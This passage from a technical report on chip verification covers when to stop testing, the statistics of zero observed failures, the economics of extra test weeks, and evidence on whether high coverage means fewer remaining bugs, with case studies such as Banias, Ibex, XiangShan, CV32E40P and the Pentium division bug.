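For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than this, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n tests would be above 95 percent. So after 50,000 tests without a failure, the team can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.00006.

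*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. The rule applies equally to chips or AI models if, as already assumed for the Pentium 4, the tests are independent and resemble real use, and the checkers catch every failure. Fifty thousand tests that all start with the same setup sequence provide less evidence than fifty thousand independent tests. Malka and Ziv leave open how many cycles of ordinary operation one harsher simulated cycle is worth.

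The design must also stay the same. Strictly, n goes back to zero whenever a designer changes the RTL, even to fix a bug. SemiWiki follows the same logic when it advises looking for an absence of bugs in code that has been stable for some time.

After 50,000 clean tests with 20 bins hit once, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.00006 on the chance that the next test fails in a way the checkers would notice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reaches a new situation is 0.0004, though the design will probably handle most new situations correctly. A team with weak checkers should pay more attention to the Good-Turing estimate, because it doesn't depend on the checkers.

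*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these limits makes the result increasingly pessimistic. Suppose a chip has 20 blocks and each has passed 50,000 tests. The 95 percent limit for each block is 0.00006, so adding the limits gives a total failure rate of up to 0.0012. But if the total were that high, the chance of seeing no failures in any block would be about e^−60. The correct 95 percent limit for the total is also 0.00006.

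*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing decisions on whatever else is known about the risk instead of on a deliberately cautious limit. Even someone who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect a rate of about 1/n after n clean tests, which is a third of the limit. A manager who multiplied the limit by the cost of a failure would therefore overstate the expected loss by a factor of three.

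### Is another week worth it?

None of these signals includes the cost of waiting. The economic rule is to stop when another week of testing would cost more than the escapes it would prevent. Hajjar and colleagues describe a version by the statisticians Dalal and Mallows, in which the total cost of testing until time t is

f(t) + a × K(t) + b × (N − K(t)).

Here f(t) is the cost of the testing itself, K(t) is the number of bugs found by then, and N is the total number of bugs. Fixing a bug costs a before release and b afterwards. Each bug that the team finds in time saves b − a, so another week is worthwhile as long as

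(b − a) × bugs expected next week > cost of the week.

A team can decide when to stop without knowing N. If a late bug costs $2 million more than an early one and each extra week costs $500,000, the team should stop when it expects to find fewer than one bug every four weeks. Bug-discovery curves can provide this forecast, and Malka and Ziv proposed using theirs to choose release dates this way.

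Lost sales can outweigh the direct costs. Semiconductor Engineering's *When Is Verification Done?* considers a chip that is three months late to a market where products last only 24 months. Suppose the company expects $100 million in sales, spread evenly over those 24 months, and loses the sales for every week it is late. A week of delay then costs almost $1 million. A three-month respin costs $12.5 million in sales plus, by the article's figures, up to $1 million for masks. Another week of testing would have to reduce the chance of a respin by about 7 percentage points to pay for itself. If a set of masks costs $10 million, SemiAnalysis's figure for 7 nanometres, about 4 points would be enough.

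The cost of a late bug is usually a guess. *The Cost of SoC Bugs* (Albin, 2016) lists missed market windows, liability, damage to reputation, and the engineering work of finding and fixing defects. Albin also looked for the origin of the familiar claim that late bugs cost ten times as much, and found that most charts of it gave no source.

SemiWiki recommends continuing to test in the background for a while after tape-out, since the team may still catch a bug before many customers have the chip. This makes an earlier tape-out less risky, because some of the remaining bugs will cost less than a full escape.

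On many projects, teams have to fit their stopping criteria to a tape-out date that is already set. In Glisic's *Verification Completion* (2021), Elihai Maicas of NVIDIA described consumer projects where someone usually sets the date at the start. Teams pass "magic" numbers from one project to the next, such as 85 percent code coverage for the first phase, and 95 percent code and 100 percent functional coverage for tape-out. Maicas thought teams should settle all the criteria before development begins, but said he had never seen that happen because specifications and targets keep changing.

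Mike Thompson of the OpenHW Group told Glisic that many projects budget for a respin that changes only the chip's metal layers, which hold its wiring. The goal for the first silicon can then be to have no bugs that prevent sample testing or early customer trials. This fits the economic rule, since a team that has already budgeted for a correction loses less when it needs one.

Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that three-quarters of projects in Siemens's 2024 survey were behind schedule, up from about two-thirds in the past. A late team with a fixed date can cut testing or features, and Glisic reports that consumer teams sometimes abandon features to meet a deadline. A team that drops a feature can exclude its coverage bins, but someone has to check that the feature's remaining logic stays switched off.

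## Does higher coverage mean fewer remaining bugs?

Teams that close coverage before tape-out usually take this as a sign that few serious bugs remain. Researchers can test that belief when they know, or later learn, which bugs a design contained. The belief combines the claim that low coverage is a warning with the claim that high coverage is an assurance, and the two need different evidence.

The warning is close to a matter of logic, because tests can't reveal a bug in a situation they never create. The assurance requires more. To catch a bug, a test has to reach the faulty logic, the fault has to produce a wrong result, and a checker has to notice. Roughly,

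chance of catching a bug = reach × trigger × notice.

Suppose a fault produces a wrong result half the time the tests reach it, and the checkers notice 80 percent of wrong results. A team whose tests reach half of the faulty logic will catch 20 percent of the bugs. If the tests reach 95 percent of it, the team will catch 38 percent, and if they reach all of it, 40 percent. These numbers are invented, and real tests reach the same logic many times, which improves the odds. But coverage can still be closely related to bug finding over a wide range and provide little information near the top of the scale, where teams decide whether to tape out.

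### What coverage found on two Intel processors

The team behind Banias, Intel's laptop processor, ran random tests first. It began measuring coverage about halfway through verification, when new bugs were becoming less common. After tape-out, the team classified all 360 RTL bugs that it had found in the previous six months. Gluska gives these totals:

| How the bug relates to coverage | Bugs | Share |
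|---|---|---|
| In a function outside the coverage model | 160 | 44% |
| In a function not yet stable enough to measure | 56 | 16% |
| In a measured function, but a case the coverage plan had missed | 37 | 10% |
| Found after improvements to the testbench or checkers | 36 | 10% |
| Introduced by late changes and bug fixes | 32 | 9% |
| Found directly by analysing coverage holes | 19 | 5% |
| In a coverage hole that nobody had analysed | 7 | 2% |
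| Other | 13 | 4% |

More than half of these bugs, 197 of 360, were in functions or cases that the team wasn't measuring, so it could have reached full coverage without finding any of them. Of these, 160 were in unmeasured functions, mostly features such as power saving and performance monitoring, which the team had left until later and chosen not to measure. They are therefore poor evidence that coverage fails where a team applies it. The other 37 are more worrying, because the team had made a coverage plan for those functions and still overlooked the cases that contained the bugs.

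Coverage work took about 12 percent of the staff effort spent on verification. Coverage holes led the team directly to 19 bugs, which Gluska admits was fewer than expected. Of these, 17 were in one unit, Steer-Decode. The other 2 were among 284 late bugs in the rest of the processor.

Steer-Decode was the most complex unit, and its verification was behind schedule. The team had time only for a basic round of random testing and cut the coverage list to the riskiest features. Elsewhere, engineers mostly measured coverage in areas they had already tested thoroughly. Gluska concludes that measuring such areas may confirm that the testing was good but does not improve the design. This fits the idea that low coverage is a warning, since the measurements were most useful where testing had been thin.

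The 19 bugs found through coverage analysis were more serious than most of the others from that period, and Gluska judges that at least 10 would probably have escaped without it. For comparison, a small team using formal verification on selected parts of Banias found several dozen bugs, 10 of which would also probably have escaped. Preventing even one respin could justify a lot of coverage work. The coverage analysis also exposed faults in almost all of the testbenches for the main sections of the chip, and engineers said that studying the coverage holes led them to write more creative tests.

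Gluska describes the finished Banias chip's logic as exceptionally clean, with very few bugs found in silicon. However, this is the project's own assessment, and it had no comparison with the same chip verified without coverage. Random testing, formal proofs and an older test suite for the whole chip may explain much of the result.

Intel used a similar approach on Merom, the basis of its Core 2 Duo processors. Gluska's 2006 conference presentation, *Practical Methods in Coverage-Oriented Verification of the Merom Microprocessor*, reports that coverage work found about 80 bugs, or roughly 8 percent of the bugs in the relevant period. Only 42 of these came directly from coverage. The rest were indirect finds, such as bugs that turned up after engineers had learned more about the design or repaired a test. Direct finds made up about 4 percent of the bugs, compared with 5 percent on Banias counted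 the same way.

The Merom team also dropped about 60 percent of its test plan from the coverage model to focus on the riskiest features. It merged only the last four weeks of results, so that old hits wouldn't count after the design had changed. Gluska reports relatively few escapes and an earlier tape-out. If that is right, a team can produce a good chip with most of its plan left out of the coverage model, as long as it chooses the remaining items well and tests the rest in other ways. But Gluska doesn't compare chips that taped out with high and low coverage scores in either account, so we can't tell whether a higher score would have meant fewer escapes.

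### Planting bugs in processors

Nobody knows how many bugs were left in Banias, so nobody can calculate what share the tests caught. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting bugs in a design and counting how many a tool finds.

The planted bugs need to resemble real ones. *Encarsia* (Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues, 2025) first studied 177 bugs in open-source processors and found two patterns. One is a signal mix-up, in which the designer connects the wrong signal, often because two signals have similar names. In the Ibex processor, for example, a designer used a partial result of an access check instead of the final one, which let programs reach debugging registers without permission. The other pattern is a broken conditional, in which the logic handles some case wrongly, perhaps because the designer forgot an exception.

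Encarsia automatically plants bugs of both kinds by swapping signals or altering conditions in the design. It then uses a formal tool to prove that each change can cause an error visible to software.

Bölcskei and colleagues used these bugs to test processor fuzzers, which run random programs on the RTL and compare the results with those of a reference model. Two of the fuzzers, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz, use coverage feedback like the software fuzzer AFL. They try variations on programs that have reached new coverage. A third, Cascade, generates programs without any feedback.

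According to the project page for *Encarsia*, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz each caught 41.67 percent of the planted bugs and Cascade caught 40 percent. When the researchers switched off coverage feedback, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz caught exactly the same bugs. Cascade was much faster, possibly because it spent no time measuring coverage. Starting the fuzzers from different programs did turn up different bugs.

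This matters because most RTL fuzzers depend on feedback. *SoK* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) lists about 20 of them, and all but a few use some form of it.

The experiment used coverage to steer a fuzzer, not to decide when to stop, so it doesn't test coverage closure directly. But if reaching new items made a bug much more likely to appear, the feedback should have helped. Bölcskei and colleagues suspect that so much happens in parallel inside a processor that nearly any input raises the score, which makes the score a poor guide to promising inputs. They limit their criticism to current structural metrics, which tools derive from the design. Functional coverage, which engineers write, could do better.

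Some of the bugs the fuzzers missed support using coverage as a warning. The fuzzers never tested certain instructions, so they could not find the bugs in them. They also missed rare situations, such as a full buffer that loses a value. A functional coverage model that included these instructions and situations would have had an empty bin for each.

Results from planted bugs can depend on how the bugs were planted. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) reports tests of eight software fuzzers on 20 targets, which took more than 83 years of processor time in total. In these tests, coverage-guided fuzzers that used simple techniques such as dictionaries (lists of useful input values) could do well on bugs planted by a tool called LAVA. A fuzzer might therefore succeed because it suits the planting method, and have less success with bugs that designers make.

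### High coverage with few bugs found

In *When Fuzzing Meets Understanding*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a fuzzer called ChipFuzzer on 90 Encarsia bugs, 30 in each of three processors. A language model writes ChipFuzzer's test programs, with two kinds of guidance. Coverage guidance directs the model to lines that no test has executed. Bug-history guidance directs it to code that resembles places where designers have made mistakes, based on 128 past bug fixes in open-source processors.

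Wang and colleagues ran the fuzzer with each kind of guidance, with both and with neither, and compared it with three existing tools. The coverage figures below are for one of the processors, RocketCore, and the bug figures are for all three:

| Method | Condition coverage | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without guidance | 61.4% | 0% |
| TheHuzz | 72.2% | 36.7% |
| Cascade | 79.3% | 40% |
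| BMCFuzz | 80.1% | 40% |
| Coverage guidance only | 88.1% | 5.6% |
| Bug-history guidance only | Not measured | 38.9% |
| Both kinds of guidance | 89.2% | 61.1% |

With coverage guidance alone, ChipFuzzer achieved higher coverage than any existing tool but caught only 5 of the 90 bugs. TheHuzz caught 33 with much lower coverage. Adding the bug history raised ChipFuzzer's coverage by only about one percentage point but increased the number of bugs it caught from 5 to 55. A manager choosing between these tools by coverage could easily have picked one that missed 85 of the 90 bugs.

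Language models write tests slowly, and ChipFuzzer needed only 645 tests to reach 75 percent coverage on RocketCore, while TheHuzz needed 17,126. This difference complicates the comparison between them, because ChipFuzzer's tests probably reached many coverage items only once or twice, the usual weakness of tests written only to fill bins. But that doesn't explain why guidance from bug history did so much better than guidance from coverage, since a language model wrote the tests in both cases.

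The bug history may also have had an advantage in this experiment. Of the 128 past fixes, 85 involved misused signals or faulty interactions between signals, and signal mix-ups are one of the two kinds of bug that Encarsia plants. Wang and colleagues made sure that no bug appeared in both sets, but the sets still contain similar bugs. The advantage is fair, since real teams can use their own bug histories too, but it may be smaller on a new design whose bugs don't resemble the old ones.

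Wang and colleagues found 35 bugs using bug history alone and 55 when they added coverage guidance. One plausible reason for the increase is that the combined system merges tests of both kinds, so it can take the setup that reaches a remote part of the design from one test and the conditions likely to trigger a bug from another.

### What software researchers found

Software researchers have long disagreed on this question. In a much-debated 2014 study, Inozemtseva and Holmes measured how many artificial errors different test suites caught in large Java programs. Suites with higher coverage generally caught more, but larger suites tend to have higher coverage and catch more errors because they contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, coverage correlated only weakly with the number of errors caught.

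Chen and colleagues challenged this result. They objected to the way the study had grouped suites by size, and their own experiments found a very strong correlation. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) reviews this dispute and describes an experiment by Wei and colleagues. In that experiment, a single fuzzer found more than half of its bugs in the last two-thirds of its run, while branch coverage rose only from 90 to 94 percent. A tester who stopped at 90 percent would have missed those bugs.

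In their own study, Böhme and colleagues ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. They sorted 341,595 reports of real bugs into 235 distinct bugs, partly by hand. Coverage and the number of bugs found were very strongly correlated, but ranking the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found gave results that agreed only moderately. Even among pairs of fuzzers with statistically significant differences on both measures, the fuzzer with higher coverage found fewer bugs on 10 to 15 percent of the programs.

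The strong correlation supports a stopping rule less than it seems to. Coverage and the number of bugs found can only rise as a fuzzer runs, so they may be correlated regardless of how many bugs remain when coverage levels off. In 7 of the study's 24 programs, no fuzzer found a bug, even though the researchers had chosen from versions known to contain more bugs than usual.

The question has become more urgent because developers often judge tests written by language models by their coverage. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the 2014 analysis with 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods. Each method had a known bug and a corrected version. A set of tests caught the bug if at least one test passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

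When the models wrote their tests from the corrected code, those with higher average branch coverage also caught more bugs. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and it was about the same when Zhao and colleagues compared sets of 5 or 10 tests. This result rests on only 13 data points, and two of the models supplied two points each because they ran in two modes. Among different samples of tests from the same model, the correlation was usually below 0.2. Coverage was therefore useful for choosing a model but much less useful for judging one model's tests.

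The relationship was weak in every comparison when the models wrote their tests from the buggy code. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even if the program stored them in different formats. The buggy version treated them as different. A model that read this version wrote a test requiring the wrong answer, so the test passed even though it executed the faulty line.

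Chip verification resembles this harder case, since the RTL may contain bugs throughout the project. Lowe and colleagues' model avoided the problem at first by working from the specification alone. But it wrote later tests after seeing the RTL, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the extra coverage from those tests doesn't necessarily mean they are good at finding bugs. Zhao and colleagues studied only Java methods, so someone would need to repeat the experiment on hardware.

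### Why first-silicon success doesn't settle it

In the Siemens surveys of real chip projects, the share of projects with first silicon good enough for production has fallen. It was 33 percent in 2016, according to Siemens EDA's *Conclusion* (2017), and 24 percent in 2022, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. It then fell to 14.4 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2026. Use of coverage has grown over the long run, but the surveys can't support the conclusion that coverage closure doesn't work or has stopped working.

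One problem is that not every respin is a failure of functional verification. Logic and functional flaws were the most common cause in 2022, but analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield were also in the top five. Siemens adds safety and security to the list for 2026. Functional verification may catch some power and clocking problems, but perfect coverage of the RTL would not repair an analog circuit or improve the yield.

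The projects have changed too. According to Siemens, the decline in success rate in 2024 was especially large among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, such as carmakers and large cloud providers. In 2026, many respondents worked on processors, graphics chips or AI accelerators. A lower success rate could mean that teams have become worse at verification, that they are attempting harder chips, or that more of them are new to the work.

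Part of the fall from 24 to 14.4 percent may come from surveying different people. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* reports that the surveys up to 2022 recruited from industry lists, while those since 2024 have used a company that supplies qualified participants. This change can't explain the further fall to 5 percent, because the 2024 and 2026 surveys recruited the same way.

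The latest fall is also unlikely to be due to chance. If all 320 people on chip projects answered the question, 5 percent is 16 of them, and the usual margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points either way. But that margin covers only random sampling error. Participants reported on their own projects, and they may have misremembered or had different ideas of what counts as success.

To tell whether higher coverage leaves fewer bugs, researchers would need to compare similar projects that taped out with different levels of coverage. The 2016 survey made a rougher comparison and found that projects with more mature verification techniques were more likely to succeed with their first silicon. Those projects may also have had more experienced engineers or larger budgets, and a project can use a technique without closing coverage.

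Two other results from that survey show how such comparisons can mislead. Smaller designs were less likely to succeed than larger ones, although they should be easier to verify. Projects that followed a safety standard showed no clear advantage over those that didn't. Siemens EDA points out that safety features make a design more complex, so a strict process could help and still appear useless because the projects that use one tend to have harder designs.

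Bug escapes from FPGA projects are a more direct measure, because they don't depend on whether a chip needed a respin for new masks. In 2024, 87 percent of these projects reported significant bugs that reached production (Siemens EDA, *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report*, 2024), compared with 78 percent in 2016. But the change in recruitment also happened between those two surveys, and FPGA teams have traditionally done more of their debugging in the lab.

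Siemens EDA offers an explanation for the decline in first-silicon success. A team can close coverage on every block, and the product can still fail because of how the hardware, firmware and power controls interact under real workloads. Different teams may own those parts, and sometimes nobody writes down how they should work together until the first chips arrive. Such failures would resemble the 197 late bugs on Banias that involved functions or cases outside the coverage model. The survey doesn't establish that these interactions caused the decline. If they did, teams could keep reaching 100 percent coverage while their coverage models included a shrinking share of what the product has to do.

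## Which bugs survived closed coverage, and why?

Chip companies publish long lists of bugs in their products but rarely the coverage they had at tape-out. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ISAAC*, count more than 2,600 published bugs, or errata, across Intel's and AMD's processor families. One AMD processor, for example, can miss a debugging breakpoint when it stores data across a memory-page boundary, but only under very specific internal timing. Outsiders can't tell whether AMD's team had no coverage bin for this case, left the bin empty, or filled it but had a checker that missed the error.

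Engineers report finding bugs in chips that had reached full coverage. In *Query Related to Si bugs*, a post on a Verification Academy forum, karthik6037 passes on a job interviewer's question about why bugs appear in silicon when code, functional and assertion coverage are all 100 percent. An engineer at the tool company Vtool wrote in Semiconductor Engineering, without giving data, that "quite a lot" of chips with faulty first silicon had full code and functional coverage.

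The best evidence that a bug survived closure would be a coverage report published before anyone found the bug. A statement by an engineer on the project is weaker evidence, and many well-documented bugs have neither. Some of the bugs below come from projects that never claimed full coverage, but they are still informative if the project could have reached full coverage without finding them.

### Situations that nobody listed

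The first Alpha 21164 chips ran an operating system and user applications, but they contained several bugs that Digital had to correct before shipping to customers. Three involved bypasses, which are shortcuts around the normal flow of data, such as passing a result straight to the next instruction without waiting to store it in a register. The three bypasses were unrelated and in different parts of the chip. Kantrowitz and Noack admit that the team would have noticed the gap in its tests if it had measured coverage of bypasses.

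One of these bugs existed only when the chip used 32-byte cache blocks and ran its external cache at speed setting 4, 5 or 6. Covering a bin for the bypass alone, or even bins for every pair of conditions, might not have exposed it. For example, some tests could use the bypass with 32-byte blocks at speed 7 and with 64-byte blocks at speeds 4, 5 and 6, while others use 32-byte blocks at speeds 4, 5 and 6 without triggering the bypass. Together, these tests would cover every pair of conditions but never all three at once.

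Teams can't list every combination of three or more conditions, so someone has to choose which ones matter.

Ibex is a small open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses and that follows RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) compared Ibex with a formal version of its specification and found a bug in its memory protection. Special registers define which parts of memory a program may use. Software can overwrite such a register completely or use a different instruction to clear selected bits. When software used the clearing instruction, Ibex did not flush its pipeline, the queue of instructions already in progress, so it checked the next instruction against the old protection settings. Ploix and colleagues don't consider this a significant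 vulnerability, but they found it in production-ready code that had already been through extensive verification.

lowRISC's *Coverage Plan* for Ibex suggests how a full score could have missed the bug. The plan doesn't require tests to combine every control register with every kind of instruction that can change it, because all these instructions use the same interface to the registers. That is a sensible reason if the only concern is whether the register gets the right value. But the processor also has to decide whether to flush the pipeline, and that was where it went wrong.

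The plan crosses pipeline flushes with instruction types, but it puts all instructions that access control registers into one category, so an ordinary write could fill the bin. Another item calls for a memory access close to a change in the protected regions, and an ordinary write could satisfy that too. Neither lowRISC nor Ploix and colleagues connect the plan with the bug, so this explanation is an inference.

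Ibex doesn't provide a proven case of a bug surviving closed coverage either, because lowRISC describes its verification as "not yet closed", while reporting more than 90 percent code and functional coverage. OpenTitan's *Line Coverage for Module* shows that tests reached 81 of the 85 lines in the wrapper that connects Ibex to the rest of the chip. Public records this detailed are unusual.

### Situations that occurred without a working check

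Another bug in the first Alpha chips caused reads and writes to the external cache to happen one clock cycle early or late. The team had expected this kind of error and written an assertion checker for it, but the checker didn't work.

Kantrowitz and Noack don't explain what was wrong with the checker. If it never ran, modern assertion coverage would have shown a hole. If it ran but accepted the wrong timing, the coverage report would have looked normal. The team's reference model was unlikely to help, because it left out the caches to stay simple and run over 100 times faster than the RTL.

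A more recent bug shows how a reference model can stop being an independent check. In *VSpector*, Jia, You and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the RTL of two open-source RISC-V processors, XiangShan and CVA6, with the written specification, one rule at a time. After inspecting the results by hand, they confirmed 73 distinct bugs, 42 of them previously unknown.

One of the new bugs makes XiangShan lose an interrupt. The processor's performance counters should interrupt the software when they overflow, but the interrupt request lasts only one clock tick. If software writes to the register of pending interrupts in that tick, the write takes priority and the request is lost. The counter's overflow flag stays set, which blocks further requests from that counter.

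A test could produce this situation and still pass. XiangShan's testbench compares the RTL with a software model called NEMU, in which the performance counters always read zero and never overflow. A direct comparison would therefore report an error whenever the RTL handled an overflow correctly. To avoid this, the testbench copies the interrupt bit from the RTL into NEMU, so the two always agree on that bit. XiangShan's developers have confirmed the bug. Jia and colleagues don't report coverage for either processor, but a bin for an overflow and a write in the same tick could have been full without anyone noticing the lost interrupt.

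### Sequences that nobody counted

The clearest claim of full coverage comes from the Vtool engineer in the same Semiconductor Engineering article, who describes a queue for data packets that had reached 100 percent code and functional coverage after a few months of work. The coverage model divided the number of packets in the queue into ranges and crossed these with packet size and other attributes.

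Engineers then plotted how full the queue was over time in each test. The tests all followed similar patterns and missed some basic sequences. For example, no test filled the queue past its limit, emptied it, and then overfilled it again. An engineer wrote a test that did this and found a bug.

The article doesn't give the cause. The first overflow may have left a flag or pointer with the wrong value, which did no harm until the queue overflowed again. The covergroup for the 8-entry queue in this report's earlier example has the same weakness, because it counts full and empty separately. Its cross has 36 bins, including illegal ones, so counting every ordered sequence of three bins would take 46,656 bins. An engineer could count this one sequence with a cover property, but would have to think of the sequence first.

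The bug survived coverage closure, but the team found it before tape-out. The account comes from a company that sells the plotting tool, and it names neither the chip nor the customer. But similar bugs do reach customers. SemiWiki lists a few published errata picked at random, and in one of them a receive queue can't recover after it overflows. The article doesn't give that chip's coverage.

### Specifications with gaps or mistakes

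Engineers derive functional coverage from the specification, so they can carry its mistakes into the coverage model. In *Verification by Documentation*, Talesara (2023) lists errors and oversights in requirement documents first among sources of bug escapes.

CV32E40P, another open-source RISC-V processor, gives some idea of how common these problems are. According to OpenHW Foundation's *Verification*, the first version's team resolved 47 issues in the RTL and 38 in the user manual. Engineers found 30 more issues when they used formal verification on the second version, including 12 instruction descriptions in the manual that readers could misinterpret.

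The team caught these issues before release, so they are not escapes, but simulation can easily miss this kind of error. If the designer and the verification engineer misread a description in the same way, the RTL, the checker and the coverage bins will all match.

A specification can also leave something out. In an example from SemiWiki, which doesn't name a chip, engineers assume nobody will switch on two settings together, and the specification doesn't define what should happen if somebody does. The hardware team chooses one behaviour, the software team expects another, and each team's work passes its own tests. The problem appears only when the real software runs on the real hardware.

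### Constraints and late changes

An engineer can also hide a bug by writing constraints that forbid a legal input. Codasip, a RISC-V processor designer, points out that simulation produces only the behaviour the testbench permits. If the same engineer then marks the forbidden cases as illegal bins, the coverage report won't show that anything is missing.

None of the teams described here blames this mistake for a bug that reached silicon. The Alpha team's random generator failed to produce one legal bus timing, but coverage exposed the problem in time.

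A similar case comes from formal verification. In their main project, Ploix and colleagues proved CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's version of Ibex with extra memory protection, correct with the optional bit-manipulation instructions switched off. Another group found a bug that affected some of those instructions. Ploix and colleagues had stated the restriction, but someone who heard only that the processor was "formally verified" could have assumed the proof covered everything.

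Late changes can bring back bugs that a team has already fixed. YosysHQ's *Examples of bugs found by RISC-V Formal* describes processors that mishandled certain reserved instruction codes. Some teams fixed this, then reverted the fix because someone misread the standard. YosysHQ doesn't name the processors or give their coverage, but if a team had kept its old coverage data, the bins for those instruction codes would still have been marked as covered after the bug returned.

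A fix can also create a new bug. In the second version of CV32E40P, a fix for a problem with slow floating-point instructions could make the processor lock up when the floating-point and integer units tried to write to the registers at the same time. Simulation caught this bug before release.

### Blocks that work separately

Several of these bugs involve two pieces of logic that each look correct. One is in XiangShan's support for virtual machines. The processor stores recently used address translations, and software can issue a request to discard those belonging to one virtual machine. XiangShan identifies a virtual machine by a 14-bit number, but the hardware that carries the request is 16 bits wide because it also carries another kind of request that needs all 16.

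XiangShan compared all 16 bits with the stored 14-bit number, although the specification requires the processor to ignore the two extra bits. If software set either of them, nothing matched and the old translations stayed in place.

Jia and colleagues had to combine code from four files to establish that this was a bug. Tests using the other kind of request could have executed every line involved and switched every bit of the shared path on and off. To expose the bug, a program has to use a translation, change it, send a discard request with one of the extra bits set, and then access the same memory again. XiangShan's developers have since fixed the bug.

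This kind of bug is also hard to find at random. Jia and colleagues ran the processor fuzzer DiveFuzz for 24 hours on each of the two processors. It found 2 of the 73 bugs and none of the 42 new ones. It also found four known bugs that their own method had missed.

The CV32E40P team signed off the first version of its main pipeline with the floating-point unit and a set of custom instructions switched off. Bugs appeared when engineers combined the pipeline with the floating-point unit. Formal verification found eight in which a slow floating-point instruction finished late and interfered with another instruction. Simulation found five more in which data passed incorrectly between floating-point instructions and the custom ones.

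Semiconductor Engineering's *Corner-Case Bug Hunting for RISC-V* describes a bug in the logic for a widely used type of bus. A read request can wait forever if the write channels are busy. The article comes from a formal verification company and doesn't give the block's coverage.

Designers can also leave out a check because they believe another block has already done it. An early version of the CHERIoT-Ibex processor did not check an address before saving it during an interrupt, because the instruction-fetch logic was supposed to have already rejected any bad address. But an interrupt could arrive while the fetch logic was still waiting for memory. Ploix and colleagues found the bug early in the design, so it is not evidence about closed coverage. Still, tests could cover both blocks thoroughly without an interrupt ever arriving during that wait.

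### How well did closed coverage hold up?

CV32E40P offers some evidence for coverage closure. OpenHW Foundation declared the first version fully verified according to its plan and published the final code and functional coverage reports. Its *Core Versions and RTL Freeze Rules* shows that the declaration applied to one configuration, with the floating-point unit and custom instructions switched off.

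For the second version, engineers ran formal verification on all the instructions, including the basic ones the first team had already verified. All 30 issues they found concerned the features that had been switched off. So the part with closed coverage held up well, although the engineers completed the proofs on the final RTL for only two of the seven configurations.

Engineers also found bugs by methods other than coverage analysis. On the first version, formal verification and human inspection each found 13 of the 47 RTL issues, while constrained-random tests found only 2. On the second version, engineers found 2 of the 54 issues by studying coverage holes.

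The second version's coverage records also explain what the tests missed. *Refresh RTL Code Coverage reports with newly proven waivers, and update documentation* (dd-BeeNee, 2024) added five proven exclusions for one module, along with notes on the remaining coverage holes and two known test failures.

In Eclipse Foundation's *Adding CV32E40Pv2 Design issues list* (2025), an engineer on the same project discounts a suspected bug in one module partly because tests had fully covered the module without any exclusions. The suspicion may well have been wrong, but full coverage is weak evidence of that, since fully covered code can still contain a bug that is triggered only by a sequence the coverage doesn't count, or that only a better checker would detect.

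Researchers have found bugs in other processors that people considered mature. *HyPFuzz* (2023) reports that CVA6 failed to raise an error when a program tried to use an invalid memory address. *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors*, from the verification company Axiomise, reports bugs in cores that had already taped out. Sun and colleagues found several bugs in a processor with multiple successful tape-outs. These results show that working chips can still contain bugs, but without coverage records we can't tell whether these bugs survived closure.

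The cases fall into eight groups by cause:

| Cause | Case | Coverage at the time | When found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination not listed | Alpha bypasses | Engineers report that they did not measure bypasses; no total published | Prototype chips |
| Combination not listed | Ibex memory protection | Public status: over 90%, not closed | After extensive verification |
| Faulty check | Alpha cache timing | No total published | Prototype chips |
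| Missing check | XiangShan lost interrupt | Unknown | In public source code |
| Sequence not counted | Packet queue | 100% code and functional, according to a tool vendor | Before tape-out |
| Unclear specification | CV32E40P manual | Not yet closed for the second version | Before release |
| Legal behaviour ruled out | CHERIoT-Ibex bit manipulation | Proof left these instructions out | By another group |
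| Late change | Reversed fixes reported by YosysHQ | Unknown | By formal verification |
| Interaction | XiangShan virtual machines | Unknown | In public source code |
| Interaction | CV32E40P floating-point unit | Public reports for the first version, with this unit off | Before release of the second version |

### The Pentium division bug

The most famous chip bug, the Pentium division bug, doesn't belong in this table. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes gave slightly wrong answers when dividing. Five of the more than 1,000 entries in the divider's lookup table were missing. Intel eventually offered customers replacements and took a $475 million charge.

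Intel estimated that about one random division in nine billion would go wrong. At that rate, engineers would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95 percent chance of seeing an error.

There is no evidence that Intel had closed functional coverage in the modern sense on the Pentium. Bentley later wrote that Intel's processor teams of that period relied on inherited tests whose coverage nobody knew. *Lecture 22* (McDermott and Warner, 2018) shows that Intel found 800 logic bugs in the Pentium before manufacture, but we can't tell from this number which table entries the tests had used.

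The Pentium bug is a better argument for coverage than against it. If Intel had given every required table entry its own bin, the missing entries would have shown up as coverage holes until a test looked them up. That test would have produced a wrong answer for a checker to catch.

### Is the coverage model always to blame?

Practitioners often argue that the team in these cases had a poor coverage model. The engineer who answered karthik6037 wrote that teams need to connect coverage to specific requirements before they can know they have verified all of them. After its 2022 survey, Siemens EDA said that a project with a bug escape might have used functional coverage, but with a poor model because its engineers were inexperienced.

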